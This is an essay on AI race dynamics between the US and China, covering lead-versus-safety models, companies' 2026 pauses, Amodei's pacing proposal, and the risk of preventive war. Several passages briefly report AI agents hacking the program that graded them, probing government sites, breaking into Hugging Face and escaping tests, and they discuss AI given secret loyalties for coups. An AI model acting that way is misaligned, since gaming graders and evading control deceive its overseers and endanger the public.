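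Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's "Safety Not Guaranteed" (2022) combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. As Hatz summarizes it, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which supports the case for a larger lead. But spending on safety can increase total risk by encouraging countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, if a new technique cuts the chance of disaster per release from 4% to 2%, and a country responds by releasing three systems instead of one, its total risk rises to almost 6%. Countries could respond the same way to safety research done during a slowdown as soon as the slowdown ended.

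In 2025, researchers at RAND modeled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both were careful, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. In the basic form of this game, a lead doesn't change what the leader does, because racing is always its best choice. A lead makes the leader more careful only if it changes the payoffs, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it lets the leader win without racing.

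*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both players may pause, both may race, both may be willing to pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races ahead. A coalition that spends its lead on safety should fear the last outcome most. In the model, that outcome ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, convincing Chinese leaders that superintelligence is dangerous would do more to protect an American pause than further export controls.

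### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in roughly the same way. Under this policy, Anthropic promises the least caution when the race is closest, and its own estimate of its lead helps determine whether it must pause.

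Even so, both leading American companies held back some of their work during the year.

| When | Company | What it delayed or stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 |
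| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August details come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press covered the September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

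The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* notes that OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. They are therefore better evidence that companies slow down after a scare than that they do so when they are ahead. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain that way. Lotz reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Anthropic delayed the training while its American competitors were close behind, so a close race doesn't rule out caution.

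Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much Anthropic gave up, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. There is some independent reason to believe the delay was real. In October Anthropic told prospective investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But the company kept selling new products, releasing updated versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI had also released new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by the end of November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

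Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that this had likely lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is the clearest case so far of a company giving up part of its lead to be cautious, though the estimate is Amodei's own.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

A company's pause doesn't slow its competitors, so Amodei has proposed slowing the whole industry. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

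1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to verification.

He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He doesn't propose to stop training models. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he also accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own, and argues that tighter controls on chips, remote access and theft could widen that lead over three to five years.

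The formula shows how much he expects of those controls. With a six-month lead and American companies at half speed, a one-year delay requires holding China to 75% of full speed, and a two-year delay requires holding it to 62.5%. Part of that reduction might come from copying, which would slow China when the United States slows, but a two-year delay would still need much stronger obstruction than there is now, a longer initial lead, or a Chinese agreement to slow down too.

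Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, The Indian Express reports. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he believes that, he has little reason to give up any of the lead, and few outside agreements could make companies slow down without his government. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that competing companies would also need an antitrust exemption before they could agree to limit progress. The article criticizes Anthropic for having committed at the time to only one step by itself, which was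 letting others watch it.

In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei revealed the training delay and said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would also let regulators block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards. The essay doesn't specify the thresholds.

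A waiting period slows research more when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so if the new one makes research *r* times as fast, a wait of *w* days loses *w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days of progress. With a model that makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses just over two days and a 75-day wait about 12. If the new model triples research speed, the losses rise to about nine days and 50 days. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little in ordinary times and most when AI was speeding up its own development, which is when Amodei most wants them to slow down.

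Companies would also need a way to measure their speed. According to thezvi, OpenAI has published figures on its models' improvement in perplexity and suggested using them as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is fairly easy to calculate, but it misses much of what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. A company could keep to a limit on perplexity and still make its agents much more capable.

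Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, but they have reportedly had less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

### What safety measures cost in speed

Rules that only require testing and disclosure use up very little of the lead. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities would add about 0.1% to the cost of a large training run. People at AI companies suggested that delays and extra staff would bring the full cost to about 1%. The next round of likely rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, that loss equals less than five days of growth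 (ln(10/9.8) / ln 5 = 0.013 years).

The estimate predates the pauses of 2026. Anthropic's six-week delay is about nine times as long as the estimated delay, and if every American company had paused for that long, they would have used up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. An argument that safety uses up almost none of the lead may be right about today's laws, but it doesn't apply to the much more ambitious idea of slowing down until alignment improves.

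Giving up compute delays a company less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. ChinaTalk makes this point about American companies in general. By the same conversion, a company that permanently moved 20% of its compute from capability work to safety would fall about seven weeks behind where it would have been (ln(1/0.8) / ln 5 = 0.14 years). The lag wouldn't keep growing as long as the share stayed at 20%, though in practice it might grow somewhat because the company would also run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic could have devoted a fifth of its compute to safety all year for roughly what it gave up by delaying one training run.

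Holding back releases might barely shrink the American lead. In ChinaTalk's example, if drafting moves Chinese companies ahead by six months and American companies keep each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the American lead might even grow. ChinaTalk adds that this wouldn't be pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside American companies.

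### What the time buys

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much more useful to study. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the extra time on alignment, more careful operations, better tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

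So far, Anthropic has reported more about its efforts than about their results. According to Diario TI, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, plans to add more than 100 others, and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Fixing security problems helps keep a model from being stolen or escaping. But the count doesn't measure how serious the problems were, and better security doesn't make a model's aims safer.

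Moving researchers to safety work may help more than waiting. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, and is a year away from building a dangerous system. It will do 1,200 researcher-months of safety work in that year. A six-month delay would raise this to 1,800. If the company instead moved 100 researchers from capabilities to safety, it would take about 13.5 months to build the system and do 2,700 researcher-months of safety work. This assumes that researchers are interchangeable and that progress depends only on how many there are, which exaggerates the benefit. Adding people also can't speed up some safety work, such as watching for problems that appear only after a model has been in use for months. Still, a leader that slows down without moving anyone to safety work wastes much of the extra time.

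AI systems could do much of the safety research, which would make a month gained later worth more than a month gained now. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows for this by letting safety researchers use a new model at once while capability researchers wait. But the people in charge have to be able to check the work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them, and automated alignment researchers might do the same if their score depended on it. A false result about alignment could be worse than no result, because the company might end its slowdown in response. According to Infobae, Amodei says researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

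Saving the lead until the last moment is also risky because leaks may shrink it. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite strict secrecy. Hatz reports that Ord concluded a leading AI project would have similar leaks, so rivals would stay close behind and leave very little time for safety work at the end. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to spend the lead during an intelligence explosion. A leader could reduce the risk by doing as much safety work as possible beforehand and using any remaining lead only for work that requires the most advanced models.

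### Whether any lead would be long enough

Tegmark's main objection is that a lead is useless if nobody can control what the leader builds. In what he calls a suicide race, everyone loses when the first uncontrollable system appears, whoever built it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race gains power over the loser. He points out that nobody has published a convincing plan for aligning AI far more capable than people, while governments demand numerical limits on risk before they allow a new aircraft or nuclear reactor.

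The objection is strongest if alignment is very hard. A lead helps only if the problem is too hard for developers to solve in time without it, but easy enough to solve with the extra months. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers will solve it without a delay, a 20% chance that they need a six-month delay, and a 50% chance that they need far longer. Spending a six-month lead on safety then raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%. If there is only an even chance that the leader will spend the lead this way, the expected gain falls to ten percentage points, and racing to get the lead could easily cancel that gain by making developers less careful.

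Amodei answers that the risk depends on how people build AI and that careful developers can make it very small. He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time that it was wrong. A promise to stop is of little use if the company can't tell when to stop. It would be more useful if Anthropic published in advance which test results would make it stop.

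Others want to stop regardless of who is ahead. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that the world needs an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. If Tegmark is right about control, stopping makes more sense than the entente strategy, but it needs China's cooperation sooner, since an American ban would not stop a Chinese project. People who think control is achievable within a year or two have more reason to keep the lead and use it for safety work.

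### Power in the hands of the leader

Even if the leader solves alignment, a long lead gives whoever controls its AI a great deal of power. According to Kumari, Altman considers loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company the two major risks of AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group might use such a lead to seize power. Today that takes soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did their jobs might obey whoever gave the instructions, or the people who trained them might have built in secret loyalties. The danger is greatest when one group has capabilities that nobody else can match.

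Some ways of buying time also concentrate power. If a company holds back its models for six months, its own managers can use systems six months ahead of those available to outsiders, including most of the government. Merging the leading American laboratories would lengthen the lead and end the race among them, but it would also remove the competitors best placed to notice and resist an abuse of power. Keeping several strong laboratories spreads power more widely but preserves the competition that makes each of them hurry.

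Critics argue that pacing itself would concentrate power in a more ordinary way. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that an agreement to limit progress would protect Anthropic and other large companies from smaller ones that can't afford the rules. The magazine says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up would struggle to find $200 million a year for this, and an evaluator with such a large contract has a reason not to upset its client. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so most small developers would be exempt, but a company growing toward the frontier would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

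The Indian Express reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports embedded evaluators and deliberate pacing but warns that a handful of companies must not control the oversight as well. Evaluators would be more independent if a public agency chose them and paid them from a fee on every frontier company, and if they reported to Congress and the courts as well as to the president. They could also look for secret loyalties in a model and check who inside the company is allowed to give it instructions. These checks would not work well against a government that controlled both the evaluators and the leading laboratory, so Congress would have to set them up before the lead became decisive.

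## Keeping obstruction from leading to war

A coalition that wants to use its lead to work on safety needs to avoid war, and obstructing rivals could lead to one in several ways. Economic retaliation could turn a trade dispute into a military one, or the two sides could arm out of mutual fear. One side could attack before it fell too far behind. A crisis over Taiwan could become a fight over chips, and a government could mistake an AI accident for an attack.

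### Economic retaliation

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and nearly all of the world's gallium. Manufacturers need rare earths for strong magnets and use gallium in some chips and radars. Since 2023, China has repeatedly restricted exports of such materials within days of a new Western control or tariff.

| What the United States or an ally did | What China did |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2023: the Netherlands published its rules on DUV machines | July 3: required licenses for gallium and germanium |
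| October 17, 2023: the United States tightened its chip thresholds | October 20: required licenses for graphite |
| December 2, 2024: the United States added HBM and more machines | December 3: banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2, 2025: the United States announced tariffs on most of the world | April 4: required licenses for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them |
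| September 29, 2025: the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries | October 9: added more rare earths and claimed control over some goods made abroad |

Beijing said it was protecting national security, but the timing suggests retaliation. The April 2025 restrictions hurt quickly, and in May Ford stopped a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. After the October rules, President Trump threatened China with an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later, he and Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended its October rules and the United States suspended the extension of its blacklist, each for a year.

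In this case economic retaliation probably made war less likely. It let Beijing hit back without force and gave Washington a reason to bargain, though the United States had to give up a control temporarily. The longer-term effect may be worse, because both governments are now trying to do without each other's supplies, and countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting.

China also retaliates against American allies. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone who would help strengthen them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

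### Arming out of fear

A security dilemma can lead to war even when neither side wants one. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. AI meets his first condition, since a data center that trains a medical model could also train one to break into military networks.

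Whether AI favors attackers is less clear. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it will, for instance by helping someone invent new biological weapons. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance and targeting would make them easier to hit.

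Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could make a crisis harder to manage. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think. A weaker state that feared losing its nuclear forces might let machines decide when to launch them, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI is hard to measure, two governments could also go to war, each expecting to win.

Obstruction can increase this fear on both sides. If China is short of chips, it has good reason to pool its compute to reduce waste, and to place its best researchers under secrecy rules so that foreigners learn less about what it still lacks. A coalition would reasonably see these steps as signs of a secret race to superintelligence. It could then tighten its controls in response to behavior that those controls caused.

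### Why a declining state might attack

"Rationalist Explanations for War" (Fearon 1995) explains preventive war as a commitment problem. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's division once it has the power to demand more. A declining state may fight now because it doesn't trust the rising state to keep such a promise.

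Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ today and *p*₂ later, and a war would cost it *c* and the rising state *k*.

1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p*₁ − *c*.
2. If it waits, the rising state can later get 1 − *p*₂ − *k* by fighting, so it won't accept less than that in a deal. The most the declining state can hope for is therefore *p*₂ + *k*.
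3. The declining state prefers war now if *p*₁ − *c* is more than *p*₂ + *k*, which means that *p*₁ − *p*₂ is more than *c* + *k*.

The state attacks if its expected loss of bargaining power exceeds both sides' combined war costs. Suppose its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and a war would cost each side 0.1. If it fights now, it gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and if it waits, it gets at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it prefers to fight.

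| Case | Expected loss | Combined costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift is certain | 0.4 | 0.2 | War |
| The shift has a 25% chance of being real | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.2 | No war |
| The shift is certain, but war would be nuclear | 0.4 | Above 1 | No war |

With combined costs of 0.2, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 50% likely to be real. A government will therefore wait if it regards superintelligence as science fiction, but may attack if it firmly believes in it. The model omits the benefits the declining state would enjoy before the shift, which are another reason to wait.

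Nuclear costs above 1 rule out war in this model, because no state can lose more than everything in dispute. But an attacker might hope to keep the war small. If nuclear war would cost 3 and a limited strike had a 10% chance of causing one, the expected nuclear cost would be 0.3, less than the loss of 0.4. A state that believes its survival is at stake will also accept more destruction than it would over a trade dispute.

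The two parts of the entente strategy have opposite effects on the risk of war. Denying China chips makes the expected shift in power larger, and cutting trade reduces what both sides would lose in a war. Slowing American development to work on safety makes the shift smaller and later, provided China can see the slowdown.

### Two governments that faced the choice

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into an almost complete embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined in. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in storage. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off all the oil, but he let the embargo stand.

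Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war. But the American shipbuilding program would soon leave their navy far behind, and they had less oil every month. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, but the Japanese army refused. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

The oil embargo on Japan is an imperfect comparison for a chip ban. Ships burn oil, so the embargo set a date after which Japan would be unable to fight. Chips keep working for years after a ban, and Chinese factories make more each year, so China falls behind without facing a similar deadline. Japan was also already waging the war in China that the embargo was meant to stop. Still, the embargo shows how a measure short of war can persuade a government that it must fight now because it won't be able to later.

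The United States chose differently when it faced a rising China. In "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe how American officials considered bombing or sabotaging China's nuclear program before it could produce a weapon. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help or stand aside, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested.

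Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little because American nuclear forces would still deter China, and that a strike would only delay the program. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing.

Japan attacked, even though it expected a terrible war, because it thought it would otherwise lose nearly everything. The United States held back, even though China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, in part because American officials decided they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Two cases can't prove much, but in both, what each country feared losing seems to have mattered more than the cost of fighting.

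### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the most alarming assessment. It starts from racing advocates' own beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If China's leaders do understand it, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and have reason to attack before it is finished. They might judge a limited cyber or conventional strike to be less dangerous than waiting.

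Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

- China fails to grasp what superintelligence means, in which case it isn't racing and the United States has little reason to race either.
- The United States hides how far it has got, which is unlikely for a project that needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many researchers.
- China expects to win, which requires a race so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

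By this argument, a coalition that secures its models faces a tradeoff. Security protects the lead by stopping Chinese spies from stealing American work, but it also leaves Beijing with one less way to keep up and more reason to use force. Good security for model weights may still be worth having, though a coalition should expect it to alarm China.

The paper's solution is for both countries to hold back. In its example, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance *q* that its rival will too is above one-ninth (about 11%), because its expected payoff is then higher from holding back (10*q*) than from racing (2*q* + (1 − *q*)).

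How much trust the two sides need depends on the payoff for racing while the other side holds back. If it were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. Above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would become the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model of the race. Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff low because they think a lone racer would still risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks those risks are small will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

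Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried about preventive war. Their RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists the variables that make such a war more or less likely and applies them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that once a state has AGI, nobody would need to speculate about what AGI could do.

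If they are right, the coalition should worry about its own behavior as well as China's. An American government that had built AGI first and then watched China catch up would be the declining state in Fearon's model. It might also believe that its new AI could protect it from retaliation.

Rendall and colleagues take an intermediate view. They expect most policymakers to keep dismissing superintelligence, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The danger could therefore stay low for years and then rise within weeks. In Fearon's model, a state that raised its estimate of the shift from 25% to 60% would switch from preferring peace to preferring war.

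This creates a problem for anyone warning governments about AI. Drawing on the RAND research, the newsletter Import AI suggests that teaching leaders how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. The effect depends on what leaders learn, though. Chinese leaders who believe that superintelligence would obey the Americans and defeat China have reason to race or attack. If they instead believe that nobody could control it, they have no reason to build it, but they may still want to stop the Americans by force unless the Americans are visibly stopping too.

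Fearon himself doubts that AI will create a shift in power large enough to fight over. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without having rehearsed the whole operation. If such a strike required 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all would work is only 37%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a leader might distrust a plan even if a very capable AI had drawn it up.

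A defender also has cheap ways to make the attacker's job harder. It can cut its weapons off from outside networks, add decoys, choose routes at random or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defense is even less likely than a perfect first strike, since bombs don't have to arrive by missile. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

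Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems and overwhelms its defenses. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, which doesn't make it improbable. Fearon accepts that even modest improvements in first-strike capability could push a threatened state into dangerous countermeasures, or make both sides more nervous in a crisis.

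His argument about the physical difficulties is convincing for the next several years, but it also weakens the entente strategy. If AI can't overcome China's nuclear weapons, an American lead is less likely to provoke an attack but gives the coalition much less power to set terms for Beijing.

Leaders may act on a false belief in any case. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, stresses in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that deterrence depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can do. He adds that China may not want to attack preventively, because it could let the Americans develop the technology first and then copy them. But this plan would be less attractive if the American lead kept growing.

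### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes the logic dies for most of the world's leading AI chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Blockading Taiwan would also be a much easier way to slow American AI than bombing data centers in Virginia, and Beijing could present the blockade as part of an old dispute.

A blockade would slow American developers without letting China catch up quickly, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. By Epoch AI's estimates, the rest of the world would end 2026 with about 15 times China's compute. If the rest of the world then received no new chips for a year and Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate, the ratio would fall only to about 12. But American developers would lose a year's growth in compute, which might be enough for a government that mainly wanted to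 stop an intelligence explosion.

Export controls change how much China and the United States would each lose in a war over Taiwan. Chinese companies that can't legally buy TSMC's best chips would lose less if the company's factories were destroyed. American companies would lose more as they come to depend on those chips, so Washington has a stronger reason to intervene. Building factories elsewhere would reduce that dependence, but some Taiwanese fear it would also make the Americans less willing to defend them.

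Any invasion of Taiwan would probably cause heavy losses on all sides. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of 24 runs of a war game simulating one. Taiwan, the United States and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. In a later series of 15 games, players could use nuclear weapons, and the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was failing.

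### An accident that looks like an attack

When a military network fails, its operators may not know whether an enemy broke in or the system malfunctioned. Fearon thinks this doubt could help keep the peace if both sides shared it, since neither could trust a complicated operation to work. During a crisis, it could make war more likely.

Suppose a rival causes one in 50 serious failures in ordinary times. If attacks become 50 times as common in a crisis while accidents stay the same, about half of all failures will be attacks (50 for every 49 accidents). Officials would rightly have blamed an outage on a software fault a month earlier, but now there is about an even chance that it is an attack. AI agents that break out of their tests would cause more accidents, some of which would look deliberate because an agent had planned them.

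In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials flooded with AI-generated data will rely too much on the machine's judgment, and a machine might fail to flag a false alarm that Petrov would have doubted.

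Mueller argues that wars hardly ever begin by accident, because leaders still have to decide to fight. This suggests that an isolated incident in quiet times is unlikely to start a war. But an incident could lead a government already considering a preventive attack to launch one, especially if it expected the other side's next move to be worse.

### What war games can and can't show

In Intelligence Rising, the best-known game about an AI race, teams play governments and AI companies developing increasingly powerful systems. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2024 report on the game draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Katzke and Futerman cite its finding that trailing teams regularly enter direct military conflict. Those teams see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence because no treaty guarantees their independence once it is in use. International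 agreements also came up repeatedly, though players often found them fragile.

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise deals with mistaken attacks. Players act as the US president's senior advisers during a large cyberattack and must consider a response before they know whether a foreign government or uncontrolled AI is behind it. The exercise is a good test of whether officials would know whom to call in Beijing and what evidence they could offer.

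In a more controlled design, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts and several language models play through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies. Researchers could run thousands of games cheaply with AI players, but the results might reflect how the models behave more than how governments would.

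None of these games can show how likely a war is. The players know nobody will die, and they expect something to happen before the session ends. More importantly, the designers decide how powerful the AI is. If they tell the players that the leader will soon dominate everyone, they have set the chance of a shift in Fearon's model to 100%, and it is no surprise that the losing teams attack. Running the game 43 times doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. Designers could learn more by varying that assumption, for example by giving half the groups ambiguous intelligence about what the leader's AI can do.

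Games are more useful for finding mistakes in a plan. A coalition could play out its next export control with people who know the Chinese government well, to see whether they read the measure as a limited restriction or as preparation for something worse.

### Lowering the risk

The coalition should keep its stated aims narrow. Katzke and Futerman point out that the "eternal 1991" in Amodei's essay gives Beijing good reason to expect the worst, and the Trump administration's talk of global dominance does the same. The coalition could instead say which capabilities it wants to delay, for how long, and what China could do to have a control lifted. Its actions would also have to match those aims. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under an American national project but only medium under today's lightly regulated competition, so a government takeover of the leading laboratories would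 need a particularly clear explanation.

Reversible measures leave room for a bargain. The truce of October 2025 was possible because both governments had rules they could suspend. Officials can restore a chip license or access to a rented data center within days, but they can't give back the years a factory lost because it lacked lithography machines. Unfortunately, controls on those machines are also among the most durable. Chip controls are easier to undo, which gives a government that expects dangerous AI soon another reason to prefer them.

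Warning a rival is harder to get right, because one that hears about a control months ahead will stockpile. Washington could instead tell Beijing privately a few days before announcing a measure, and explain what the measure doesn't cover. The oil embargo of 1941 suggests that the president should also check how officials apply a control, since they can turn a limited restriction into a total one without anyone deciding to.

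The crisis channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could help after an AI accident, but only if the people using it learn the facts in time. Companies would need to be required to report serious incidents to their government within hours. The government would also need permission to share some of the technical evidence with the other country, such as records of what an AI agent did, because an assurance without evidence would not be convincing in a crisis.

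The hardest task is to leave China a future it could tolerate. In Fearon's example, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If it expected to keep a chance of 0.35, its loss would be 0.15, less than the combined costs of war of 0.2, and it would prefer peace. A promise to treat China well isn't enough, because a much stronger America could break it. China needs something that would still protect it if that happened.

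To reduce the risk of war, the United States could most obviously reassure China about its nuclear forces. It could refrain from using AI to hunt Chinese submarines and mobile missile launchers, and accept that China will hide its weapons better and perhaps build more of them. It could also share some of AI's benefits early and rule out attacks on Chinese laboratories aimed at preserving an American monopoly. Many American officials would hate to give up a possible military advantage. A coalition that wants to dominate China would find these terms unacceptable, but one that wants an extra year or two for safety work could accept them and still get that time.

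## Turning a lead into an agreement

The American lead won't last forever. China will probably have a much larger chip industry in the 2030s, and copying or theft could close the gap sooner. Unless the coalition intends to dominate China permanently, it needs an agreement before its lead ends. Otherwise it may be careful for a year or two and then see a rival build the same systems without taking that care.

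### What a follower needs before it signs

A follower will sign if a deal looks better than no deal, even allowing for the risk that the leader breaks it. Suppose that no deal is worth *N* to the follower, a deal the leader keeps is worth *K*, and a deal the leader breaks is worth *B*. If *q* is the chance that the leader keeps its word, the follower should sign when

*q* > (*N* − *B*) / (*K* − *B*)

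If *N* is 0.3, *K* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.1, the follower has to be more than 50% sure that the leader will keep the deal. If obstruction makes having no deal worse for the follower and lowers *N* to 0.2, it only has to be more than 25% sure. But obstruction may also destroy trust. If it lowers the follower's confidence in the leader from 60% to 20%, the follower will no longer sign.

One approach is to bargain from strength, which lowers *N*. The leader builds a long lead and then offers terms, as Aschenbrenner proposed. The follower gets a share of AI's benefits and a promise that the leader won't use its advantage to crush it. But the follower has little reason to believe this promise, because by then the leader could break it with almost no consequences for itself.

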